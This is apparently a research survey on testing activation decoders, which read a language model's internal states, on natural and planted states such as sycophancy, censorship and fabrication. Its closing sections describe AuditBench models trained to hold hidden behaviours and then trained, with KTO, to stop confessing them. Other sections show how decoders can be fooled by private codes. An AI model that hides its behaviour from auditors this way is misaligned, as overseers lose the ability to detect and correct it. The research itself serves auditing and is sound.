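Researchers can test whether a decoder uses the activation at all by asking it the same question without one. Jakkli and colleagues did this for three censored topics in Chinese models. They also asked an ordinary copy of Qwen the same questions after giving it the transcript. The table shows how many of three answers detected censorship.

| Topic | AO with activations | AO without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the transcript |
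|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The AO detected censorship in five of nine answers with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine answers are too few to show that activations made the AO less accurate, but enough to show that a correct answer on these topics is not evidence that it read the activations. The AO can draw on the same censored facts as Qwen, and questions such as whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting already include the topic. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training the AO to answer all kinds of questions also made it less censored. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the AO without activations as a standard check.

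That run is an imperfect control because AOs always receive activations in training and may guess differently without them. Activations from unrelated prompts can serve as a second control. Bersia and Gaintseva collected about 300 for each model with a secret word, using prompts that should not involve the word, such as "What is 15 times 27?" If the AO still often names the word from these activations, it is guessing.

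Guessing can inflate a decoder's score even when the decoder has no special knowledge of the case. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a decoder on a set of model organisms with different target words, and counted how often each word appeared in the descriptions of every organism. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of the other organisms, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct organisms whose word was something else. The score for the organism whose word was "book" was therefore far too high. The same check is easy to run on natural states. If a decoder mentions pleasing the user in 40% of its descriptions of ordinary arithmetic, the same mention in a sycophantic case is weak evidence that it detected sycophancy.

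To test whether the decoder adds anything to the transcript, researchers can do a text-only run, in which a language model reads the transcript and answers the same question. In the backtracking study, a model that saw only the tokens the activations came from got none of 181 cases right, but it got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. The AO did better than both, though its lead would probably have been smaller over a model that read the whole transcript.

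As a stronger text-only baseline, Bauer and colleagues trained a twin of the AO on the same objective, but gave it all the text up to the activation instead of the activation itself. The twin starts as a copy of the target model, so it can compute much the same activations as it reads. It performed about as well as the AO. They ran this experiment once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result held up, AOs would not help with monitoring, but they would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a model that differs from the decoder.

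A text-only reader copied from the ordinary model lacks the habit that researchers fine-tuned into the target, so the decoder has an advantage over it on many planted tests. On a natural state such as sycophancy, the reader has the same habits as the target, and the advantage may disappear. The problem is probably widespread, since *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Li and colleagues finding that existing decoder benchmarks can be solved from the transcript alone. A test builder can look for natural cases where reading the text is known to fail. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* offers nine tasks on written reasoning where language models and human reviewers both often do no better than chance.

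A decoder can also do worse when it shares a habit with the model it reads. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* describes AOs trained from models that already had a quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and these AOs rarely identified that quirk. An AO trained from an ordinary chat model likewise starts with that model's natural habits, so it may have the same difficulty identifying them. Planted tests usually avoid this problem because researchers train the AO from the model before planting anything.

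### Answers that lean one way

Bauer and colleagues found that AOs based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activation. The remedy is to ignore the word the oracle writes and use the probabilities behind it. For each case, the score is

s = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher s than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two sycophantic answers score −1 and −2, and two ordinary answers −3 and −4. The oracle answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1 because both sycophantic answers rank above both ordinary ones.

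On AObench's sycophancy task, the original AO had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues add in the forum version of their work that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable. For questions with two named options, researchers can also average the log-probability difference between the options over both orders, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

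AUC measures how well the decoder separates the cases, but an auditor with one transcript also needs a threshold. A threshold that works on planted states may fail on natural ones and mislead the auditor, even if the decoder's AUC is the same on both. A good test reports both AUC and the accuracy on natural states at the threshold set on planted ones.

Free-text answers can be biased in a similar way. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the AO for the number Qwen3-32B was about to write, it repeatedly answered 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369. They note that the correct number might still have ranked high among the AO's possible answers, but they did not test this. AObench's number task won't settle the question either, because it only requires the numbers in an equation the model has already read, which text inversion is enough to recover.

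*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an AO's confidence, testing four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on secret words. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each candidate directly worked best. For free text, the best measure was agreement among twenty sampled answers, which needed only five labelled words for tuning.

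Bauer and colleagues also used agreement between samples to filter the AO's answers about secret words. The AO named the right word 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. All of these results come from planted states. An oracle that answers 10 for every sum would probably also give consistent answers across samples, so researchers have to check whether agreement still predicts accuracy on natural states.

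### The disagreement over sycophancy

Bauer and colleagues' paper attributes the near-chance results of the earlier study largely to the bias towards "No", though their forum version calls it only part of the problem. The forum version's more cautious wording is better supported. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC of 0.60 for their AO with activations from the model's full reply (their summary gives about 0.55), against 0.77 for the probe that they scored on its own training data. A bias towards one answer does not lower an AUC based on probabilities, so it can't by itself explain the difference between 0.83 and 0.60.

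The two tests differed in several other ways:

| | Jakkli and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen3-32B | A Qwen model, size not stated for this figure |
| Cases | Scruples dilemmas where a hint reliably flips the answer | Cases based on Scruples |
| Activations | Points in the prompt and reasoning, or the full reply | The written reasoning, usually 20 or more positions |
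| Question | Whether the user influenced the answer, or the model is biasing it | Whether the response is sycophantic |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Reading more positions generally seems to help. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues scored the AO's explanations out of five. The average was 1.26 with one activation, 1.54 with five, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. Qwen3-8B with the full text did about as well as the AO with 20 activations. More positions also give the decoder more text to reconstruct, so the text-only run matters even more with a wide window. Too few positions can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because the AUC of 0.60 already came from the full reply.

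The wording of the question may matter more. An AO might recognise from its tone that an answer is sycophantic without detecting that the user's influence changed it, which is what Jakkli and colleagues label. If AObench's cases differ in tone or in the position they defend, an AO might achieve a high AUC there by detecting those differences, which may be easier than detecting the change.

Chance is another possible explanation. The standard error of an AUC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases, is roughly the square root of

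[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

If Jakkli and colleagues had ten cases of each kind in total, which is one reading of their description, the standard error is about 0.13. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both the score expected from guessing and the later result. With 200 independent cases of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.03, and chance could not explain the difference.

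How they computed the AUC also matters, but they do not specify it. An AUC calculated from written yes/no answers is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. An oracle that always answers "No" then gets 0.5, however well its probabilities separate the cases. If they computed the AUC this way, bias could explain much more of the difference than a reader would assume from the label "AUC".

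The probe result also suggests that the two tests are not equivalent. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. Yet their figure for the original AO is higher than the 0.77 of a probe that had already seen the answers. The most likely reason is that AObench's cases or activations are easier to separate, but nobody seems to have run both scoring methods on the same cases. Until someone does, the earlier test's weak result remains unexplained, although 0.83 shows that an AO can rank some sycophantic answers well. Neither figure has an identical-token control, so even the higher one may partly reflect text inversion.

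### Vague answers and false rivals

Jakkli and colleagues questioned the AO at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning, and 49.4% of its answers were vague or generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of many maths problems. More specific answers were often made up. For example, the AO mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens when the problem was about ice cubes in a frying pan.

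The value of a claim depends on how many activations it would be true of. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Denamganaï, defines the informativeness of a claim c as

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which c is true. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of every activation is worth 0 bits, one that is true of half is worth 1, and one that is true of one in a thousand is worth about 10. A scorer who marks all true claims equally rewards the decoder for saying as little as possible.

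AObench uses a language model to judge how specific each answer is. The full set of training changes raised the chance-adjusted specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205, but Bauer and colleagues warn that such judges are noisy and recommend checking answers by hand. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) relies less on a judge's impression. It asks one question about the gist of the source text and one about a detail, and measures how many names and numbers in the decoder's output match the source. It also counts repeated outputs, which would expose an oracle that answers 10 to every sum. These are good checks against vagueness, but a decoder can pass them all by text inversion, so they don't show that it has read a natural state.

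A better control for natural states is to have the decoder choose between the true answer and equally specific false ones. Jakkli and colleagues gave the AO four possible reasons for backtracking, and it chose correctly in 66% of 15 questions. A language model that saw only the tokens the activations came from, such as ". Wait", scored 47%. With 15 questions, that is a difference of three answers. The text-only score is well above the 25% expected from chance, so some answers may have been guessable from the options.

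Denamganaï built the rivals much more carefully, for one published NLA that reads layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The NLA's own description counts as the true account. Each false account, c, goes through the reconstructor, and the score is the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the rebuilt activation and the real one, h:

score(c, h) = cos(reconstructor(c), h)

The true account goes through the same process, and the test counts how often it scores higher than a rival. When the rivals described other conversations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons, across 40 conversations. When the rivals differed from it by a single claim, it scored higher in only 60.2% of comparisons, across 35 conversations. The 95% interval for that figure is 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

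This seems to be because the reconstructor responds mainly to how much of the wording changes. Substituting the description of another conversation increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than the 0.06 degrees for a rival with one false claim. The reconstructor may still respond weakly to truth. The original won 60.2% of comparisons against rivals with a false claim, but only 48.0% to 50.9% against rivals with a single word swapped at random, which need not make any claim false.

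The experiment is a reason for caution about NLA scores in general, but it doesn't measure how well an NLA describes refusal or sycophancy, because all the false claims concern the conversation and Denamganaï did not run a text-only control. The result also moves towards 50% for reasons unrelated to the reconstructor if the NLA's description was already wrong on the point that the rival changed, since there is then no reason for either account to score higher. The design still carries over well to natural states. For a refusal, the rival to "the model is about to decline" might be "the model is about to comply with a warning", with the rest of the description unchanged.

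### Words that help reconstruction but are false

A decoder's words can depend on the activation and still be false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, separated the two by changing one claim at a time. If r(z) is the reconstruction score of a description z, and z′ is the same description with one claim changed, then the claim counts as grounded when

r(z) − r(z′) > τ

for some small threshold τ. On this definition, a claim is grounded if the reconstructor relies on it, whether or not it is true.

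Dingeto first applied this to a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims counted as grounded. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered only 28% of the topics known to be in the activations. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the NLA seems to succeed mainly by conveying the gist.

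The opposite problem appeared in small models where Dingeto knew the exact content of every text. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used a false word and the reconstructor had learned what to rebuild from it. Switching to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer cut the share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the description from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

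The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The verbalizer's stated words were grounded 48% of the time but true of the text only 6% of the time. Dingeto then used a method called RECAP, which trains the target model itself to keep certain words easy to detect in its activations. After this training, a new verbalizer's claims about those words were true 44% of the time. A probe also distinguished true claims from false ones better with RECAP (AUC 0.965) than without it (0.823).

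Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, and Denamganaï found little sign of private wording in the larger published NLA. When another model rewrote a description plainly, reconstruction typically worsened by only 2.1% as much as when the description was replaced with one from a different conversation. Private codes may therefore be rare in practice. But good reconstruction of a natural state can't rule them out, because a private code improves reconstruction. A test needs a label from outside the NLA to do that, and for claims that a probe can check, the probe is more reliable than the NLA.

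### A scoring protocol

Researchers should score planted and natural states in exactly the same way so that they can compare them. The steps below combine the controls in an order that has researchers wait to run the decoder until they can interpret its results. No published study appears to have used the whole sequence.

1. Fix the cases, labels, layer, token positions and questions in advance. Use the same number of positions for planted and natural states, since more positions alone can raise a score.
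2. Train a probe on the same activations and score it on new cases. If the probe fails, a failure by the decoder says little.
3. Give the full transcript to the model from which the decoder was trained, and ask it the same questions. If it already scores near the maximum, drop the state from the comparison, because the decoder has no room to show that it adds anything. For a state planted by a prompt, run this both with and without the planted instruction.
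4. Run the decoder without activations, and then with activations from unrelated prompts. These runs measure what it guesses from the question and from habit.
5. Run the decoder on the real activations. Score yes/no answers by the difference in log-probability, average over several wordings and both orders of the options, and report AUC. Then set a threshold on the planted states and report the accuracy it gives on the natural ones, since an auditor may have no natural labels with which to set one.
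6. For open questions, have the decoder score the true answer against false rivals of equal length and detail, and check that a text-only reader can't pick out the true one. Also sample at least ten free answers, and record how often they agree and how often the agreed answer is right.
7. Repeat the test on pairs with identical tokens and different earlier context. Count a success only if the answer changes in the direction the labels predict.
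8. Report the decoder's AUC, the AUC of each control, and the decoder's lead over the best control. Compute the intervals by resampling whole prompts, because several activations from one prompt are not independent cases.

The decoder's lead over the best control should be the main figure for comparing states, but it should be reported with the raw scores. When researchers plant a state by adding a vector and leave the text unchanged, a text-only reader can only guess, so its expected AUC is 0.50. Natural states usually leave some trace in the text. A decoder with an AUC of 0.80 on both would lead by 0.30 on the planted state, but by only 0.10 on a natural state where the text-only reader reaches 0.70. The decoder may have read both activations equally well, so a smaller lead on natural states does not by itself mean that they are harder to decode.

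## Varying the strength of the state

Strength is the easiest aspect of difficulty to vary, because a researcher who plants a concept by adding a vector can add more of it. Papers on decoders use "injection strength" for two different settings. Planting strength is a property of the state, and measures how strongly a researcher adds a vector to the model under study. Feeding strength is how strongly the researcher then adds the resulting activation to the decoder, so changing it does not change the state being read.

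### Planting strength and feeding strength

Let h be an activation in the target model, u a concept's direction with length 1, and m the median length of activations at that layer. Planting the concept with strength α gives

h′ = h + α · m · u

This is the version that Bazzani and Mossing use. If g is the decoder's own activation at a placeholder, feeding h′ into the decoder with strength λ gives

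g′ = g + λ · ‖g‖ · h′ / ‖h′‖

Karvonen and colleagues use this formula for AOs, with λ = 1. Bauer and colleagues found that doubling λ slightly raised the overall AObench score. Their hallucination score, where higher means fewer made-up details, rose more, from 79% to 85%. They suspect that a stronger activation helps because language models tend to give all tokens similar weight and rarely base an explanation on a single one.

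For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead scale each activation to length 1, multiply it by a fixed constant and put it in place of a token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. In Bauer and colleagues' experience, every Qwen3-8B oracle given activations this way did significantly worse than one using the formula above, though they did not run a formal comparison.

Changing λ changes the decoder for every state, so λ can't explain why one state is harder to read than another. A higher λ might still help more with weak states than strong ones, and an average over AObench tasks would not show this. A fair comparison between planted and natural states therefore uses the same λ for both.

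Both schemes discard the length of h′, but this hides the planting strength only partly. Suppose h has the median length and u is at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the concept's part of the activation is α / √(1 + α²) and the original content's part is 1 / √(1 + α²). Raising α from 0.5 to 1 increases the concept's part from 0.45 to 0.71. Beyond a certain point, planting the concept more strongly mostly removes the original content. Raising α from 4 to 8 halves that content's part, from 0.24 to 0.12, but increases the concept's part only from 0.97 to 0.99.

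Some decoders may also keep the activation's length. Bersia and Gaintseva describe adding the target's activation to the oracle's with a multiplier of 1, and they do not mention matching lengths. If they did exactly that, a longer activation also had more weight inside the oracle, so the two kinds of strength were no longer separate.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) multiplies the raw concept vector by α without first scaling it to length 1. It mostly uses α = 4 in Gemma3-27B, where concept vectors have an average length of 4,664, give or take 982, so the added length varies from about 14,700 to 22,600 across that range. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead scales the addition relative to the length of the original activation. Because a strength of 4 can therefore refer to additions of very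 different sizes, test reports should give the added length as a fraction of the original activation's length.

### The range in which planted concepts are readable

The March 2026 tests of published AOs mostly found failures on natural states, but one of their better results came from a planted state of adjustable strength. The researchers steered a model with a "pirate" concept vector, using coefficients from 0 to 1. At each coefficient, they asked the AO five questions, including what the model was thinking about and whether it was behaving strangely.

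At a steering strength of 0.15, the model's text was nearly identical to its unsteered text. A language model that read only the text found no change, but the AO detected one. By 0.5, the text had changed completely. At 1.0, the model produced nothing but fours, and the AO returned empty answers.

The result at 0.15 is valuable because text inversion can hardly explain it, but it comes from a single concept. A question about strange behaviour also tends to prompt a "yes", so the AO's answers at 0 are just as important as its answers at 0.15. The empty answers at 1.0 are harder to interpret. Either the activations were too unlike those the AO had trained on, or the model was no longer in anything like a pirate state, in which case the label was wrong and the AO didn't miss anything.

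More systematic evidence comes from experiments in which models report on their own activations, without a separate decoder. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey computed a vector for each word by taking the model's activation on "Tell me about" that word and subtracting its average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

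Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths, the model typically reported nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even higher strengths often produced garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

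Besides strength, the model's reports depended on what was injected and on the question. The model missed some concepts at strengths where it reported others. It reported no injections of random vectors until the vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey injected concepts at strength 2 in the best layer and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

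These numbers don't transfer directly to decoders. In self-reports, the network that receives the injection also writes the answer, so a strong injection can damage the answer. A decoder uses its own undamaged weights and may tolerate stronger states. It also doesn't need to recognise that a thought was injected, which is harder than naming the thought. But since no single range of strengths suits every concept in self-reports, there is little reason to expect one to do so for decoders.

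Ordinary steering experiments support the same conclusion. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) classifies outputs as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered. The range of α that works differs substantially between concepts in both position and width. Steering succeeds much less often for low-level concepts, such as the use of emojis, than for more abstract ones. Two states planted with the same α can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, so using one α for every concept does not hold strength constant in any useful sense.

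Leaving some answers out of the analysis can also hide the effect of strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports strengths from 3.5 to 6 for a Qwen model and from 3 to 11 for a Llama model, with answers becoming less coherent as strength rises. Its detection rates exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers. This makes sense for a study of introspection, but it means the rates cover a smaller share of the trials at high strengths. A decoder test should count empty and garbled answers as failures and report them separately.

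Choosing the best strength in advance creates a similar problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* runs 1,000 trials at each combination of layer and strength, with strengths from 1 to 8, and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy. The choice uses separate calibration data, so it doesn't contaminate the final scores, but those scores describe the state at its most readable. Nobody tunes natural states this way, so a planted test should report accuracy at every strength tested, including those at which the decoder fails.

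A planted state's effective strength also depends on which layer the decoder reads. Bazzani and Mossing added their concept vectors at layer 12. Their standard NLA was trained on activations from layer 24, but it mentioned the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. The layers between 12 and 24 had presumably weakened or transformed the added vectors.

### Placing a natural state on the same scale

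Nobody chooses α for a natural state, so it has to be estimated from the activations. If the state has a known direction u, as refusal does, the simplest method is projection. A researcher computes the coordinate u · h for cases with the state and for matched cases without it, and divides the difference between the averages by the median length m:

natural strength = (average of u · h with the state − average of u · h without it) / m

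The result is in the same units as Bazzani and Mossing's α. Lindsey took a similar measurement without injecting vectors. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about a word unrelated to the sentence, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between their activations and the word's vector. The similarity was higher when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was higher than for unrelated words. Although the prompt planted this state, the same measurement also works on natural states.

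Projection only captures what lies along the chosen direction. For sycophancy, where one direction explains only part of the behaviour, it would make the state look weaker than it is. The activation shift, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, needs no direction. It compares a fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's activation on the same prompt and at the same token. After scaling both to the same length, with θ as the angle between them, the shift is

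shift = 2(1 − cos θ) / σ²

The numerator is the squared distance between the two scaled activations. The denominator σ² is the average squared distance of the original model's scaled activations from their mean, computed on neutral prompts. Both are averages over the vector's coordinates, each scaled to have a typical size of 1.

Suppose activations have a median length of 100, and an activation's refusal coordinate is 30 when the model refuses and 0 in a matched case where it complies. The natural strength is 30 / 100 = 0.3. If the rest of the activation has length 100 and stays the same, the cosine between the two activations is 100 / √(100² + 30²), or about 0.958. The squared distance is then 2(1 − 0.958), or about 0.084. With a σ² of 0.4, the shift is about 0.21. Doubling the strength to 0.6 more than triples the shift, to about 0.71, because the shift depends on a squared distance. In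 this example, the two measures rank the states in the same order but space them differently.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues take a shift above 1 to mean that fine-tuning moved the activation further than neutral prompts typically differ from each other. The threshold for that interpretation should be 2, because σ² measures distance from the mean, and two prompts chosen at random differ by 2σ² on average.

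For a natural state, there is usually no original model that lacks the state. Comparing a chat model with its version before chat training would capture everything that training changed, not just sycophancy or refusal. A better adaptation, apparently untested, is to stay within one model and compare activations on identical tokens after different contexts. The resulting shift still includes every other effect of the changed context. A researcher could estimate the size of those effects from pairs of different contexts, neither of which induces the state.

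### Reconstructing the activations of fine-tuned models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the shift to study whether an NLA still works on fine-tuned versions of its original model. They applied the published NLAs for four open models to 20 versions of each model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. They used ten neutral prompts and ten that demanded the secret word, and took activations at four points in each prompt.

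The table gives the median shift and the average change in the fraction of variance explained. A negative change means the NLA reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations less well than the original model's.

| Model | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: change in variance explained | Secret-word prompts: shift | Secret-word prompts: change in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
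| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |

The shift was roughly three to five times larger on prompts about the secret word than on neutral ones. The strength of a planted habit therefore varies with the prompt and token position, so reading a fine-tuned model only on neutral prompts tests a much weaker state than the model's behaviour on the relevant prompts would suggest.

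Llama had the largest shifts and by far the largest loss in reconstruction. Across its individual activations, variance explained fell by 0.28 for each additional unit of shift (correlation −0.74). The two Gemma models lost only 0.08 to 0.10 per unit, with correlations of about −0.3, and Qwen showed no relationship. The same size of shift can therefore affect NLAs very differently, harming some and not others. Llama's NLA also started from a higher level, and it still reconstructed the fine-tuned versions about as well as Qwen's NLA reconstructed the original Qwen.

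The experiment also included two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B that other developers had released for general use. Human-Like-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had received one light round of preference training to make its tone more conversational, and reconstruction did not change significantly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, followed by new instruction training. The original NLA reconstructed this model's activations too poorly to remain usable.

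These two models are closer to real training than the secret-word models are, and they suggest that a decoder still works after light fine-tuning but not after extensive retraining. They are weaker evidence about the effect of strength. Blasi Núñez and colleagues related shift to reconstruction only for the secret-word models, so a large shift plausibly caused the Coder failure, but the experiment does not establish this. Training on more than five trillion tokens also changes what directions in the activations mean, and a decoder could fail for that reason even where the shift is moderate.

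Good reconstruction doesn't show that the NLA has read the planted state, because a description can convey the gist and still leave out the secret word. The team tested whether the NLAs could name the secret words in the same 80 models, but did not correlate their success with the shift. The model-level results don't suggest a simple relationship, since Llama had larger shifts than Gemma-3-27B but a lower highest recovery rate. That comparison is loose, because the recovery test used differences between activations instead of single activations, and took them from other prompts and positions. Correlating shift with recovery across the 80 models, at matching positions, would be an easy first test of the strength axis.

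### Strength as a predictor on natural states

Strength may be a useful predictor because a state that takes up more of the activation should be easier to read. The AO's detection of the pirate vector suggests this for weak planted states. But a strong planted state may push activations outside the range the decoder trained on, and the Llama results give this some support. If both are true, a decoder's score would rise with strength at first and then fall.

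Natural states probably lie mostly on the rising part of such a curve, an inference based on their occurring in the ordinary model that supplied the decoder's training activations. A researcher who plants states near the top of the curve will find that strength has hardly any effect, and one who plants them beyond the top will find that stronger states are harder to decode. Either result would be misleading about natural states. To estimate an effect that could carry over, researchers have to plant states at strengths that cover the range measured in natural cases.

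Normalising activations weakens the argument further, because the decoder then cannot detect a state that only lengthens the activation. The problem is more serious for decoders that read the difference between two activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues scale every vector, including differences, to a fixed length. If fine-tuning moves an activation ten times as far in one model as in another, but in the same direction, the decoder receives exactly the same input for both. Strength can then matter only indirectly, because unrelated variation is likely to make up a larger share of a small difference.

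No published study appears to have measured both the strength of natural states and a decoder's success at reading them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes close with an experiment that steered models along a direction for evaluation awareness at several strengths, using 1,000 prompts from the MASK benchmark. Steering towards awareness made the models mention it more often, though the size of the increase depended on the model and the layer, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. The direction corresponds to a state that also arises naturally, but the experiment varied it artificially and measured the models' own text, not a decoder's answers.

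Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test is the closest counterpart using natural states. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete, such as looking up an identifier when the necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented the missing value without admitting it. An NLA then described activations from the invented passage, and a judge scored whether each description indicated that the information was made up. The false-positive rate on transcripts without fabrication was about 1%. The researchers built the tasks but did not plant the fabrication or any internal recognition of it.

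They varied how many neighbouring activations they averaged before giving the result to the NLA, which changes a signal's strength relative to unrelated content. If the unrelated content at w positions is independent, averaging shrinks it to about 1/√w of its length. A signal present at all w positions keeps its size, so it becomes √w times stronger relative to the rest. A signal at only one position shrinks to 1/w of its size, so it becomes √w times weaker relative to the rest. With 16 positions, each of these changes is a factor of four.

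The results fit this account. The NLA's descriptions mentioned fabrication more often as the window widened, then less often once it extended beyond the invented passage. By contrast, descriptions named secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, and recovery of those words fell steadily with wider windows. This is some evidence that relative strength matters for reading a state nobody planted. But a wider window also contains more of the invented text, which the NLA might recognise as implausible without reading any awareness in the model. Scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLAs. They varied the input within one kind of state, so the result doesn't show whether stronger natural states are easier to read than weaker ones.

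A more direct test could weaken a natural state gradually. Let h₁ be an activation from a case with the state, and h₀ one over the same token in a matched case without it. A researcher could give the decoder

h(β) = h₀ + β(h₁ − h₀)

for values of β from 0 to 1, with a probe scored on the same mixtures. If the decoder's score rises with β for refusal but stays flat for sycophancy while the probe's score rises for both, then weakness alone would not explain the failure on sycophancy. The mixtures between 0 and 1 are artificial, so the comparison should also include natural cases that differ in strength on their own, such as requests the model refuses firmly and requests it only just refuses.

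## Varying how the model acquired the state

Two models can show the same habit equally often but have acquired it in different ways. One may have trained on thousands of documents about an AI system that flatters its users, the other on thousands of flattering replies. Researchers who plant states mostly use one of these two kinds of narrow training, whereas refusal and most sycophancy come from broad training on many tasks. If the training method affects what a decoder can find in the activations, scores on planted states depend partly on the researchers' choice of method, which has no counterpart in natural states.

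### Documents and demonstrations

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, doubting AI regulation or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. There are four versions for each behaviour, because they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model to conceal it.

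The first way to instil a behaviour is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Claude Opus 4.1 turned a short description of the behaviour into a fictional account of researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, and the target model trained on them. The documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it, but the trained model shows the behaviour when a prompt says that the model is PRISM-4.

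The second way, transcript distillation, trains the model on demonstrations. The researchers instructed a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful to act as if it were PRISM-4 and had the behaviour. Another model held 3,000 conversations with it, including borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear. The researchers then trained the target model to produce the assistant's side of these conversations and of 3,000 ordinary ones, which kept its behaviour normal elsewhere.

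The two routes differ in content and amount of training as well as form. Half of the transcript data is unrelated to the behaviour, while Sheshadri and colleagues mention no unrelated text among the documents. They made one pass through each dataset with eight examples per step, so the documents gave about 5,000 training steps and the transcripts only 750. They also don't describe adjusting the training to make the behaviour equally strong across versions. They checked that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the ordinary Llama did, which is a much weaker condition.

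### Training the model not to confess

Many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked unrelated questions. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for transcript-trained ones, probably because the documents contain ready-made descriptions of the behaviour. This suggests that a decoder that answers in words may recover a state more easily if it was planted with documents.

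To make the models more secretive, the researchers had an automated system try to extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite each confession so that it revealed nothing. They used these rewritten replies in one of two ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the target model to produce the rewritten replies. This makes them more likely, but it never directly penalises a confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from replies labelled good or bad. Here the rewritten replies are good and the original confessions bad. For a reply y to a prompt x, KTO compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy, π₀:

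r = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

A good reply has the value σ(β(r − z)) and a bad one σ(β(z − r)), and training increases the average value. Here σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, z estimates how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The average therefore rises when confessions become less likely as well as when the rewritten replies become more likely. According to the blog post, KTO reduced confessions to about 2% in document-trained models and 1% in transcript-trained ones.

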